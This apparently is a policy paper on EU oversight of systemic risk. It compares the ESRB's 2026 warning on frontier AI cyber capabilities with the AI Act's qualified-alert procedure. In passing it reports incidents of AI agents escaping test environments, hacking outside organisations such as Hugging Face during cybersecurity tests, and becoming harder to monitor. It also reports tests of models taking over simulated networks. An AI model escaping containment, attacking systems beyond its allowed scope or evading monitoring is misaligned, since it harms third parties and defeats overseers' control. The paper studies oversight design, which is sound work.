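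The effect of threatening a direction is harder to assess. In 2014 the Committee could not yet order the regulators to limit mortgages relative to borrowers' income, but the government had said it would grant that power, and did so the next year. The regulators' quick compliance could mean that they expected an order otherwise, or that they agreed with the policy.

There is little sign that publicity alone makes governments act. The EU repeats its Semester advice publicly every year, yet governments fully implemented few of the recommendations before the recovery money arrived. The effect of having to explain is even less clear, since the Committee's best-known success may not have involved that duty. Researchers could compare how quickly the PRA and FCA act on the Committee's recommendations with and without comply or explain. But if the Committee saves the duty for requests it expects the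 regulators to resist, the comparison would understate the duty's effect.

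## The ESRB's 2026 warning on frontier AI models

On 25 June 2026 the ESRB's General Board adopted Warning ESRB/2026/3, about a danger from outside finance. Some new AI models can find flaws in software and use them to attack computer systems, and the ESRB feared that such attacks could disrupt many financial institutions at once. The Board published the warning on 7 July, and the ECB and other supervisors responded the same day, although nobody has to reply to a warning.

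### From "elevated" to "severe" in three months

The General Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, even though it thought macro-financial risks had eased overall, according to the ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026). That summary, published on 2 July, did not mention the warning, so for five days outsiders knew only that the board had become more worried about cyber risk.

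In the spring, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had announced models that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and work out how to exploit them. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note published with the warning, includes test results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the test, a model tries to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed an average of about 11 steps (34%). The newest models could complete all 32 on the same budget. The ESRB acknowledged having little data on real-world use, but found the available evidence broadly consistent.

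In December 2025, before these models appeared, the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee published a broader report on AI and systemic risk. The committee looked largely at financial firms' own use of AI. If many funds rely on similar models, for example, they may all sell the same assets at once. Malicious use was one concern among several, and the remedies the committee discussed, such as competition policy and changes to capital and liquidity rules, would do little to stop a cyberattack.

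The June 2026 warning therefore covers only part of the committee's concerns. Lagarde returned to the rest in a speech on 30 September. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were already using generative AI, and she said its growth was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions.

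### Which models count

The ESRB's warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), defines frontier AI models as "advanced general-purpose AI models capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". This definition depends on what a model can do, whereas the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk depends on the computation used to train it.

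The ESRB did not specify how large an effect must be to count as material, or who decides, so a chatbot that helps criminals write convincing emails might qualify. This vagueness does little harm in a warning, because no duty depends on the definition. But a rule for the providers of such models would need a test that they could apply to their own models before release.

### Less time to repair software

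Banks need time to repair their software. Someone who finds a serious flaw often gives the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. After publication, human experts used to need days or weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack. The ESRB warned that AI models can do this in minutes or hours.

A bank can't install every software fix as soon as it arrives, because a faulty one can bring down a payment system. Suppose a bank can test 20 urgent fixes a week and normally receives 10. If AI helps people find flaws faster and 50 fixes arrive each week, the bank's backlog grows by 30 a week. It can install some untested and risk an outage, or leave known flaws open while it tests. Many banks use the same software, so they may face this choice at the same time, and one flaw may expose all of them.

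The ESRB expects AI to strengthen defences eventually, because the same models can help a bank find flaws in its own systems. But in the short to medium term it expects attackers to gain more. They can use a new model immediately, while a bank has to keep its services running, follow rules on testing changes and wait for its suppliers.

This imbalance between attackers and defenders is one of three "asymmetries" the ESRB described. Another is between well-equipped and poorly equipped institutions, since some security costs are about the same whatever a firm's size. A security team costing €2 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a bank that earns €2 billion, but 4% for one that earns €50 million. Because financial institutions are closely connected, a successful attack on the weaker bank could also harm the stronger one.

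The remaining asymmetry is between jurisdictions. The ESRB's note places the leading AI providers in the United States and China, with the French company Mistral as the only prominent exception. Anthropic and OpenAI had both restricted their latest cyber models to selected organisations, which could use them to find and repair flaws. At first, none of these organisations were in the EU. Access later expanded to institutions in some member countries, but Anthropic then withdrew it, citing US export controls. European authorities were therefore assessing a threat from models that few Europeans had been able to try.

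### A warning without a deadline and a letter with one

The ESRB called its act a warning "of a general nature". It cited Articles 16 and 18 of its founding regulation but not Article 17, so it imposed no duty to act or explain, and it set no deadline. It told authorities that they "should be aware" of the asymmetries and should reflect its concerns in their supervision and policies. An authority could do that by adding a paragraph to next year's work plan, and no one would assess whether the paragraph was adequate. The ESRB itself committed to reassessing the risk every quarter and considering other action when needed.

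The ECB set the deadline of 31 October 2026 that appears in the warning. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, gave the deadline in a letter of 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), to the heads of the banks that the ECB supervises directly.

| | ESRB warning | ECB letter |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | EU institutions and member countries | Chief executives of the euro area's significant banks |
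| Request | Take account of the risk in supervision and policy | A plan with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and timelines |
| Deadline | None | 31 October 2026 |
| Follow-up | The ESRB reassesses the risk every quarter | Supervisors discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress; the ECB compares all the plans |

Buch worded the letter as a request, but it came from an authority that inspects these banks and can impose binding requirements on them. She also tied it to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that already requires financial firms to manage their technology risks. A bank that ignored the letter would risk supervisory action that a ministry ignoring the ESRB would not face.

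Buch's tone was calmer than the ESRB's. The ESRB described a "paradigm shift" in cybersecurity, whereas she wrote that the developments "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones. Her description is probably more useful to a bank, because it leads to work its staff already know how to do, such as installing fixes faster, watching networks more closely and replacing old systems.

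The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire for banks on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider changes to inspections and other supervisory work case by case. This frees specialists for urgent repairs, but it also makes supervisors wait five months longer for the answers, at a time when the ESRB rates systemic cyber risk as severe.

A bigger weakness is the letter's coverage. The ECB directly supervises mainly the largest banks in the euro area, so its deadline did not apply to smaller banks, insurers, investment funds, or banks based in countries outside the EU's banking union, such as Sweden. Yet in the mildest of three hypothetical scenarios in the ESRB's note, criminals attack small and medium-sized banks, non-bank financial firms and crypto companies. Many of the firms that might be attacked first therefore had no deadline from the ECB.

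National supervisors could close this gap. The law firm A&O Shearman predicted in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* that Germany's BaFin and its counterparts elsewhere would make similar demands of the banks they supervise.

### The response up to December 2026

The three European supervisory authorities welcomed the warning the day it was published, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow reported that they had promised to monitor the models and were working with national supervisors to clarify what they expect of financial firms. This work could reach many of the firms that the ECB's letter did not, such as insurers and funds.

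The three European supervisory authorities later published suggestions for firms, which the law firm Linklaters describes in *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*. They also asked vendors, who are closer to the source of the problem, how they identify and reduce the risks, and planned to use the answers in deciding on future oversight. DORA gives the three authorities a role in overseeing technology companies that are critical suppliers to finance, but it would not cover a company that makes a model dangerous to banks without selling anything to them.

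Supervisors were still discussing the subject in the autumn. The EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026) lists external dependencies and emerging technologies among the key vulnerabilities of the EU financial system. In the foreword to the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers were increasing operational risk. One of the review's three special features was about AI and cybersecurity.

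Another feature addressed a concern closer to the scientific committee's. It found that firms relying on the same AI technology could face shared risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

It is too early to tell whether the October plans have made banks safer. The ECB does not appear to have published any findings from them by early December, five weeks after the deadline. It promised to share its conclusions with the banks but did not commit to publishing them.

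The ECB's regular review of banks gives some indication of how much work remained. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported in November that the review had found cyber and ICT weaknesses at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three quarters had received poor scores. These results come from ordinary supervision and do not measure the effect of the letter, but they could serve as a baseline for judging progress in later years.

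The ESRB warned of risks again in early December. *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026), an article on the Greek news site iefimerida, reported on 4 December that the board saw a danger to European financial stability. Its headline referred to a possible "triple shock" involving cyberattacks and AI.

No public recommendation on frontier AI appears to have followed the warning by then, though the ESRB may have issued a confidential one. Five months is short compared with the timelines of the ESRB's housing work, but the AI capabilities that prompted this warning changed within months.

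The ESRB could make an obvious recommendation, that national supervisors collect action plans from smaller banks and insurers by a certain date. Each supervisor would then have to act or explain. In December 2021 the ESRB used a recommendation to call for a coordinated EU response to major cyber incidents, and financial authorities now have a framework for sharing information and coordinating in such a crisis.

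### Did the warning move supervisors?

On a favourable reading, the ESRB warned quickly and supervisors gave the warning force. The board published it much sooner after adoption than its housing warnings. The ECB's letter, in which Buch referred to the warning, followed the same day, with a deadline and a named recipient at every bank.

However, the timing does not show that the ESRB caused the letter. The warning that the board adopted on 25 June already cited the ECB's request for plans by 31 October as an example of what authorities were doing, so the ECB must have been preparing the letter before the warning was public, and probably before the board voted. Lagarde leads both institutions, and the two documents refer to each other, so the announcements were coordinated.

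The ECB would probably have written to its banks even without the ESRB's warning, since supervisors had also been worried for some time. Frank Elderson of the ECB's Executive Board had called for banks to become more resilient against AI-enabled attacks, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience*. British authorities had issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience in May, and BaFin had stepped up its work on cybersecurity by then. A&O Shearman called the ECB's letter a "logical and anticipated" response to the threat.

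The warning may have had more influence on authorities that were less prepared, such as insurance supervisors or central banks outside the euro area. Similar deadlines from several of them in the coming year would be better evidence of the ESRB's influence than the ECB's letter, provided these authorities had no such plans before July.

### Banks cannot fix software they did not write

A less flattering reading is that the ESRB advised those who bear the risk because it could not instruct those who create it. It wrote that an effective response would have to involve AI providers, software makers and security firms as well as banks and authorities, but it then addressed its requests mostly to supervisors and, through them, to banks.

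When someone discovers a flaw in a program that many banks use, each bank may be able to install a fix within a day, but they all have to wait for the program's maker to write one. Buch nevertheless reminded banks that they remain "fully accountable" for risks from the technology services they buy. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to handle flaws properly, but it does not apply in full until December 2027, more than a year after the banks' plans were due. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for authorities to act on big technology companies' poor record of fixing flaws and to develop "quick and dirty" answers in the meantime.

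Still, the ESRB had good reason to concentrate on defence. It expects criminals to obtain comparable models eventually, through theft, leaks, open release or their own development. An order to Anthropic or OpenAI would not protect a bank from a model downloaded elsewhere, so even a board with full powers over AI companies would need banks to repair their systems faster.

Both providers were American companies that had already limited who could use their models, and the ESRB complained in part that these limits kept Europeans out. It wanted measures to give the EU and its member countries adequate access, so that banks could use the models to find flaws in their own systems. When Anthropic withdrew access, it cited American export controls. No European authority can lift those controls, so power over the company might not have helped much.

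The EU does have powers over models on its own market, through the AI Office. In its note, the ESRB described the interpretation and enforcement of the AI Act as "possible avenues" for addressing some of its concerns. In the warning, it listed the Act among the relevant laws but did not ask the Commission to use it. The Commission has a vote on the General Board, so the ESRB could easily have made this request.

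The warning is weakest on the problems that neither banks nor their supervisors can solve. The ESRB wrote that measures to secure access to new models were needed and that software makers had to take part in the response, but it did not make any authority responsible for arranging either. If European banks still can't use the best defensive models a year from now, or still wait weeks for urgent fixes, nobody will be required to explain why to the ESRB.

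## The AI Act's qualified alert

The AI Office can investigate AI companies, whereas the ESRB could only write about them. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the Office a qualified alert. An alert differs most from an ESRB recommendation in the recipient's obligations to the experts.

### Two grounds for an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert if it "has reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets Article 51's conditions for being classified as a systemic-risk model.

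Suspicion is a fairly low bar, because the panel doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. But the risk must be concrete. Evidence that a particular model can break into software used by hospitals across Europe would probably qualify, but a general worry that AI is advancing too fast would not.

The second ground for an alert covers models that the AI Office may have missed. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the legal standard for high-impact capabilities. Some providers may fail to do so, and some highly capable models may fall below the computation threshold. According to *Recital 113*, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, alerts should make the office aware of such models.

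A qualified alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert. The panel can include information it gathered itself, so a published experiment might be enough to support an alert. Unlike an ESRB recommendation, the alert does not have to propose a remedy.

### What the Commission can do after an alert

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, just over half the threshold. Panel members find that the model can take over the control systems of power stations, and they send an alert.

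The Commission could start by demanding documents and other information from the company. It could also classify the model as posing systemic risk. The company would then have to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gave new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

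The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks only if the model is already classified as having systemic risk. It can evaluate other models only to check whether the provider has complied with the Act, and only if the documents are insufficient. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists alerts as a particular reason for an evaluation of systemic risks. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the same access to the model as the provider's employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

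If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. Article 93 calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Read literally, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission asks a company to reduce the risk but not before it asks for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall.

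If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can act more quickly by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. But it must first find that the provider appears to have broken the Act, so this power would not cover a company that followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model.

One cross-reference in the Act looks like a mistake. Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a basis for designating a model, even though the other ground for an alert is the one about classification. Article 51 refers to alerts without distinguishing between the grounds. The mistake should do little harm, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

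### Thirty-one votes and three people who can see the documents

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's detailed rules. It lets members start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, so the AI Office can't prevent one by not asking for it.

Sending the alert requires a simple majority of all the panel's members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. If 40 members vote and 30 of them are in favour, the alert fails despite having three quarters of the votes. An ESRB warning with the same support would pass, because the ESRB counts only members who are present. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. If the panel used this method for alerts, absent members would count in favour.

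A rapporteur, the panel member who leads a task, can ask the AI Office to obtain confidential documents from the provider if a third of the panel (20 of 60 members) agrees. The office has two weeks to process a complete request. If it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must give the panel its reasons. Even a justified request does not guarantee the documents, since the European Commission's *Article 91* page says only that the Commission "may" send the provider a request.

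This procedure is poorly suited to alerts that members start themselves. Only an appointed rapporteur can ask for documents, and the Commission and the panel's secretariat control the appointment. Members drafting an alert on their own initiative may therefore need help from the office they are urging to act. They would also be unpaid, because the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

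If the provider hands over the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see them, normally three people in all. The other 57 members would have to vote on the alert without seeing part of the evidence. Some may reasonably hesitate to accuse a company on that basis.

### Two weeks to decide, but no duty to explain

Under Article 19 of the 2025 regulation, the AI Office must evaluate an alert and decide whether to launch any measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. If it decides not to, it must close the alert. It has two weeks from the day it receives the complete alert.

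The word "complete" lets the office delay its deadline by asking for more information. Suppose an alert arrives on 1 March. On 14 March the office asks for more test results, and the experts send them on 28 March. The alert counts as complete only then, so the deadline moves to 11 April. The office could ask another question before that date, and the regulation sets no limit on how often it may do so.

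The AI Act's preamble describes the effect of an alert more strongly than Article 90 does. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163* page, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the panel has no right to an investigation.

The office therefore breaks Article 19 if it has a complete alert and does nothing for two weeks, but it appears to comply if it closes the alert on the first day without explanation.

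The same regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, or a national authority's request for the panel's help. It doesn't require reasons for closing an alert, which makes it hard to argue that Article 19 implies such a requirement. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions, but it is unclear whether this would help the panel, because closing an alert doesn't change the panel's own legal position.

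Every panel member has signed a confidentiality declaration, so confidentiality is a poor justification for keeping the reasons from the panel, though it might justify keeping them from the public.

Model providers and companies that build products on their models have stronger rights than the panel. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, a provider is entitled to know the grounds for a measure against it, under rules that the Act borrows from EU product law. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider, and if the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing them. The panel has no equivalent right when its alert leads to proceedings.

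The two-week deadline would also be difficult to enforce. A member country or the European Parliament could in principle take the Commission to the Court of Justice for failing to act, but would first have to know about the alert. The AI Office must inform the AI Board, where national governments are represented, before it launches a measure, but it need not tell the Board about an alert it closes. Yet it must report regularly to the Board on the panel's requests for documents and its decisions on them, so governments would hear about a refused request but not necessarily about a rejected alert.

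Even if the office decides to act, it may do little. The mildest measure is a request for information, so the office could respond to an alert about an imminent danger by asking the provider for a document. Article 19 does not oblige it to do more once it has the reply. However, the panel's secretariat, after consulting the chair, would then have to appoint three members to advise on the measure, and they could urge the office to do more.

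The office also prefers informal methods. The European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes compliance dialogues with providers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. If the office thought a conversation would solve the problem, it might close the alert and talk to the provider. That could be sensible, but the panel would have no right to be told the outcome.

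### The addressee helps to run the panel

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat organises hearings, manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission chooses the experts and decides after two years whether to renew their terms. It also appoints the chair and vice-chair from among the members, after the panel recommends candidates. According to the Commission's page on the panel, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

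The AI Office can even dismiss an expert who breaks the independence rules. The rules are reasonable and someone has to enforce them, but the AI Office also receives the panel's alerts.

This matters most when an alert implies that the office has made a mistake, as it would if the office had spent months in dialogue with a provider and concluded that its safeguards were adequate. An expert who hopes for a second term may hesitate to vote for such an alert. But when the panel reports a model the office has never examined, both want the same thing.

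The experts have some protection. They serve in a personal capacity, may not take instructions from anyone and can start an alert without permission. Most work at universities, so they don't depend on the Commission for a living. Like the panel, the ESRB relies on an institution that it addresses, since the ECB provides its secretariat. Unlike the central bankers on the ESRB's General Board, the AI Office has no vote on what the panel sends it.

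Experts must also be independent of AI companies. They cannot work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their judgment. The 2025 rule is difficult to apply to an expert whose employer tests models for AI companies. It covers the expert's own contracts, although the expert must also declare other interests. The 2026 regulation is stricter for experts who evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf, because the Commission must consider shared ownership, management and funding, as well as contracts over at least the previous 12 months. A panel member could therefore be independent enough to vote on an alert but not to carry out the evaluation that follows.

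### Would the public hear about an alert?

Under Article 12 of the 2025 regulation, the secretariat must publish "opinions or recommendations" that the panel provides as part of its tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act. Alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68* page. An alert also contains a reasoned opinion about a model, so the secretariat arguably must publish it.

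The case against publication is slightly stronger. The Commission gave alerts their own chapter in the regulation and required a secure channel for sending them, which would make little sense if alerts were normally published. In the rule on hearings, it also listed alerts separately from the panel's tasks under Article 68(3). It could easily have added alerts to the list in Article 12 if it had wanted them on a public website.

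Even if Article 12 covers alerts, the secretariat can withhold anything that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". Most alerts about a dangerous capability would probably contain such information. Removing the sensitive passages might be enough to avoid withholding the whole alert, but the secretariat, which the AI Office co-runs, would decide that.

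Panel members could not safely publish the alert themselves, because they must keep confidential information secret and the Commission can dismiss those who do not. The provider might not see the alert. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the provider can ask for access to the file, but that right does not cover the panel's correspondence or internal documents. The Commission would still have to disclose the documents it cites in its preliminary findings.

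The Commission must keep a published list of models with systemic risk, so designations are public. But a new entry would not show whether the panel had prompted it, and an alert that the office closed would not appear on the list.

### The record up to December 2026

The Commission invited applications to join the panel in the summer of 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the 60 members, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

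The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. By then, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the public knew, officials said in a news report carried by Euronext. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 staff.

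The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In September a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

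The Commission's demands for information from OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October, when the German news agency dpa-AFX reported them in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) on the 9th. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed five days later. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

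The panel held a special meeting on these incidents on 9 October. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every containment breach by a model, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed since. In late November, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

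On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. Members discussed how to begin work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

There is no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert by early December. The Commission mentioned none in its account of the November meeting or on its page about the panel. But it may not have to publish alerts, so the panel could have issued one without any public mention. Still, the known events can be explained without an alert, since the companies reported the incidents themselves and the office sent its first requests more than six weeks before the special meeting.

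An alert in October would have given the office little new information. Its main effect would have been to start the two-week deadline, but the office was already asking questions. Working informally let the panel influence those questions within weeks, without 31 votes or a formal accusation. But the office can drop an informal suggestion without taking any decision.

The incidents also exposed a possible limit on alerts. Constantin reported that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers the testing of models. If they are right, the panel could identify a concrete risk from a model that a company is still testing, and the AI Office might have no power to act. Models have already attacked outside organisations during tests, so the exemption could exclude some of the most urgent cases.

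### Compared with an ESRB recommendation

| | ESRB recommendation | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | General Board, mostly central bankers | Scientific panel of independent experts |
| Who receives it | Countries, supervisors and other authorities | AI Office |
| Subject | A risk to the financial system and what to do about it | A suspected risk from one model, or its classification |
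| Remedy | Required | Not required |
| Votes needed | Two thirds of votes cast | Majority of all members |
| Deadline | Set in each recommendation, often months or years | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Duty to respond | Report action or justify inaction | Decide whether to launch a measure |
| Who assesses the response | ESRB | Nobody |
| Who learns of a refusal | Parliament, Council, Commission and ESRB | No one outside the panel has to be told |
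| Publication | If two thirds of votes cast are in favour | No clear duty |
| Recipient's power over the risk | Varies; some need a new law | Can demand information, evaluate, restrict or recall |

The qualified alert gets a faster response than an ESRB warning or recommendation, and its recipient has more power to act. Luxembourg needed a new law before it could limit mortgages, and the ESRB waited years for some answers. The AI Office already has the powers it needs for a model on the EU market, and must decide within weeks whether to start using them.

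The ESRB's rules on refusals are much stronger than the AI Act's. The Dutch government had to give reasons for refusing a lower mortgage limit, and assessors publicly rejected those reasons. The AI Office could turn down a well-supported alert for an equally political reason, such as fear of a trade dispute with the United States, without having to write that reason down.

In this respect an alert is closer to the ESRB's confidential emergency warning to the Council, which also goes privately to a body that can trigger binding powers and does not have to explain itself. But an alert goes to a single office, whereas the Council consists of ministers from every member country, any of whom could object if the others ignored the warning.

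The ESRB's published grades may be generous, but outsiders can use them to count how often authorities refused to act. If the AI Office closed nine out of ten alerts, it would not have to disclose this.

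## Choosing addressees and consequences for AI alerts

Only the AI Office receives a qualified alert, and it can close the alert without giving a reason. Lawmakers could strengthen these alerts by having them sent to more people, requiring more of the office, or both.

### Who could act on an alert

Suppose the scientific panel finds that an AI model can break into the software that controls water pumps. Several kinds of addressee could act on this finding, but each has some reason to keep quiet.

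| Addressee | Power to act | Knowledge | Motive to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulator | Can demand documents, test the model, and restrict or recall it | Depends heavily on what the provider hands over | May already have judged the model safe, or may fear a trade dispute |
| Model provider | Can change or switch off the model within hours, unless people have downloaded it | Knows the model best, but not the water companies' systems | Could lose sales or face lawsuits |
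| National authorities | Can warn and inspect water companies, but have little power over the model | Know which local systems matter most | May have neglected earlier inspections |
| Water companies | Can install fixes or disconnect pumps from the internet | Know their own systems, but not the model | Could lose customers' trust |
| Legislature | Can create missing powers, but needs months or years | Depends on what others tell it | May want the AI industry's jobs and investment |

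The provider can act fastest, but it is a poor judge of whether it has done enough. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives examples of how much these companies decide for themselves. When OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes. This may overstate the model's abilities, but it makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous one. OpenAI also released the model although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, but promised a few days later to embed outside evaluators in the company. Martino Lena thinks all these decisions may be defensible, but the companies made them and largely chose how far to justify them.

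The regulator is a better main addressee because it can compel a provider to act, but it lacks knowledge of the models. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. The EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of its developers, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

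An alert that goes only to the regulator and the provider leaves out the people an attack would hurt. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked another company, Hugging Face. A local failure of this kind could spread across organisations and borders, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The UN General Assembly set up this panel of 40 experts, which is separate from the AI Act's panel.

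Legislatures act too slowly for emergencies, but only they can close gaps in the law. For example, Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI systems a company builds purely for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime, although companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

Governments are also considering an international addressee. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Uuk reported in November that Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI.

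### Asking each addressee for what it can do

The panel could split the alert about the water pumps into separate requests. It would ask the AI Office to investigate the model by a set date, and the provider to block the attack and keep records of anyone who tries it. National cybersecurity agencies would tell water companies which systems are exposed, and the companies would disconnect them or install a fix. The maker of the pump software would need a request too, because nobody can install a fix until the maker writes one. The ESRB's 2026 cyber warning was weak on this point.

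Mehta proposes a similar division of work. A government clearinghouse would receive reports and pass them to groups of defenders, with separate groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have an agreed response plan, so everyone would know before an incident who had to act. Mehta designed this as a voluntary pilot for AI systems that companies use internally, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

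When an alert is split among several addressees, each may wait for another to act. The same problem could explain why larger financial stability committees were less likely to raise capital buffers. The AI Office should therefore be accountable for the whole response, even where others carry it out. More recipients also make a leak more likely, so water companies should not receive a description of the attack.

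Unless lawmakers gave the panel a wider list of addressees, the AI Office would have to pass on the other requests itself.

### A ladder of consequences

The mildest consequence of an alert is a duty to reply by a fixed date. The AI Office already has a two-week deadline, so lawmakers would only need to require reasons and limit how often the office can extend it.

A published reply would put more pressure on the office. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that the office publish a summary of its decision on every alert. It also wanted the alerts themselves published, without anything that would identify the model or its provider. The Commission's final regulation in 2025 contained neither duty, but it let the panel issue alerts by simple majority, as the institute had wanted.

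At the next step, an alert would automatically oblige the AI Office to evaluate the model. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends "if-then" rules of this kind, in which governments decide in advance which dangerous capability triggers which measure and who must carry it out. Nobody would then have to predict when the capability will arrive. An open letter summarised by Uuk supports the same order of steps, but not automatic ones. In it, the think tank The Future Society, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to follow its requests for information with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines.

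Automatic evaluation would need more staff and, at least for models outside the systemic-risk class, a change in the law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. If an evaluation took four people six weeks, the office's 36-person enforcement unit could finish 78 a year with no other work.

Under provisional safety duties, an alert would immediately place a model in the systemic-risk class, and its provider would have to follow the extra safety rules until it showed that they were unnecessary. The AI Act already puts the burden of proof on providers whose models exceed the computation threshold. Mehta suggests something similar for companies' internal systems. If a model crossed a threshold in a test for dangerous capabilities, controls such as limits on its network access would tighten immediately. But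 Mehta's trigger is a test result, and a provider could more easily dispute a vote by experts who only suspect a danger.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a successful rebuttal. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a model belongs in the systemic-risk class only if it both has high-impact capabilities and presents a systemic risk. On that reading, a provider could avoid the duties by disproving either condition.

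Mehta worries that a government could use powers like these to punish companies it dislikes, and suggests judicial review and a requirement that legislators renew the system regularly. For the same reason, provisional duties should expire on a fixed date unless the AI Office confirms them.

Restricting or withdrawing a model is the most severe consequence and should need much stronger evidence than a demand for a reply. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies this principle to a possible government-led project to build very powerful AI. It recommends that developers report capabilities well before they become dangerous enough to justify pausing the work.

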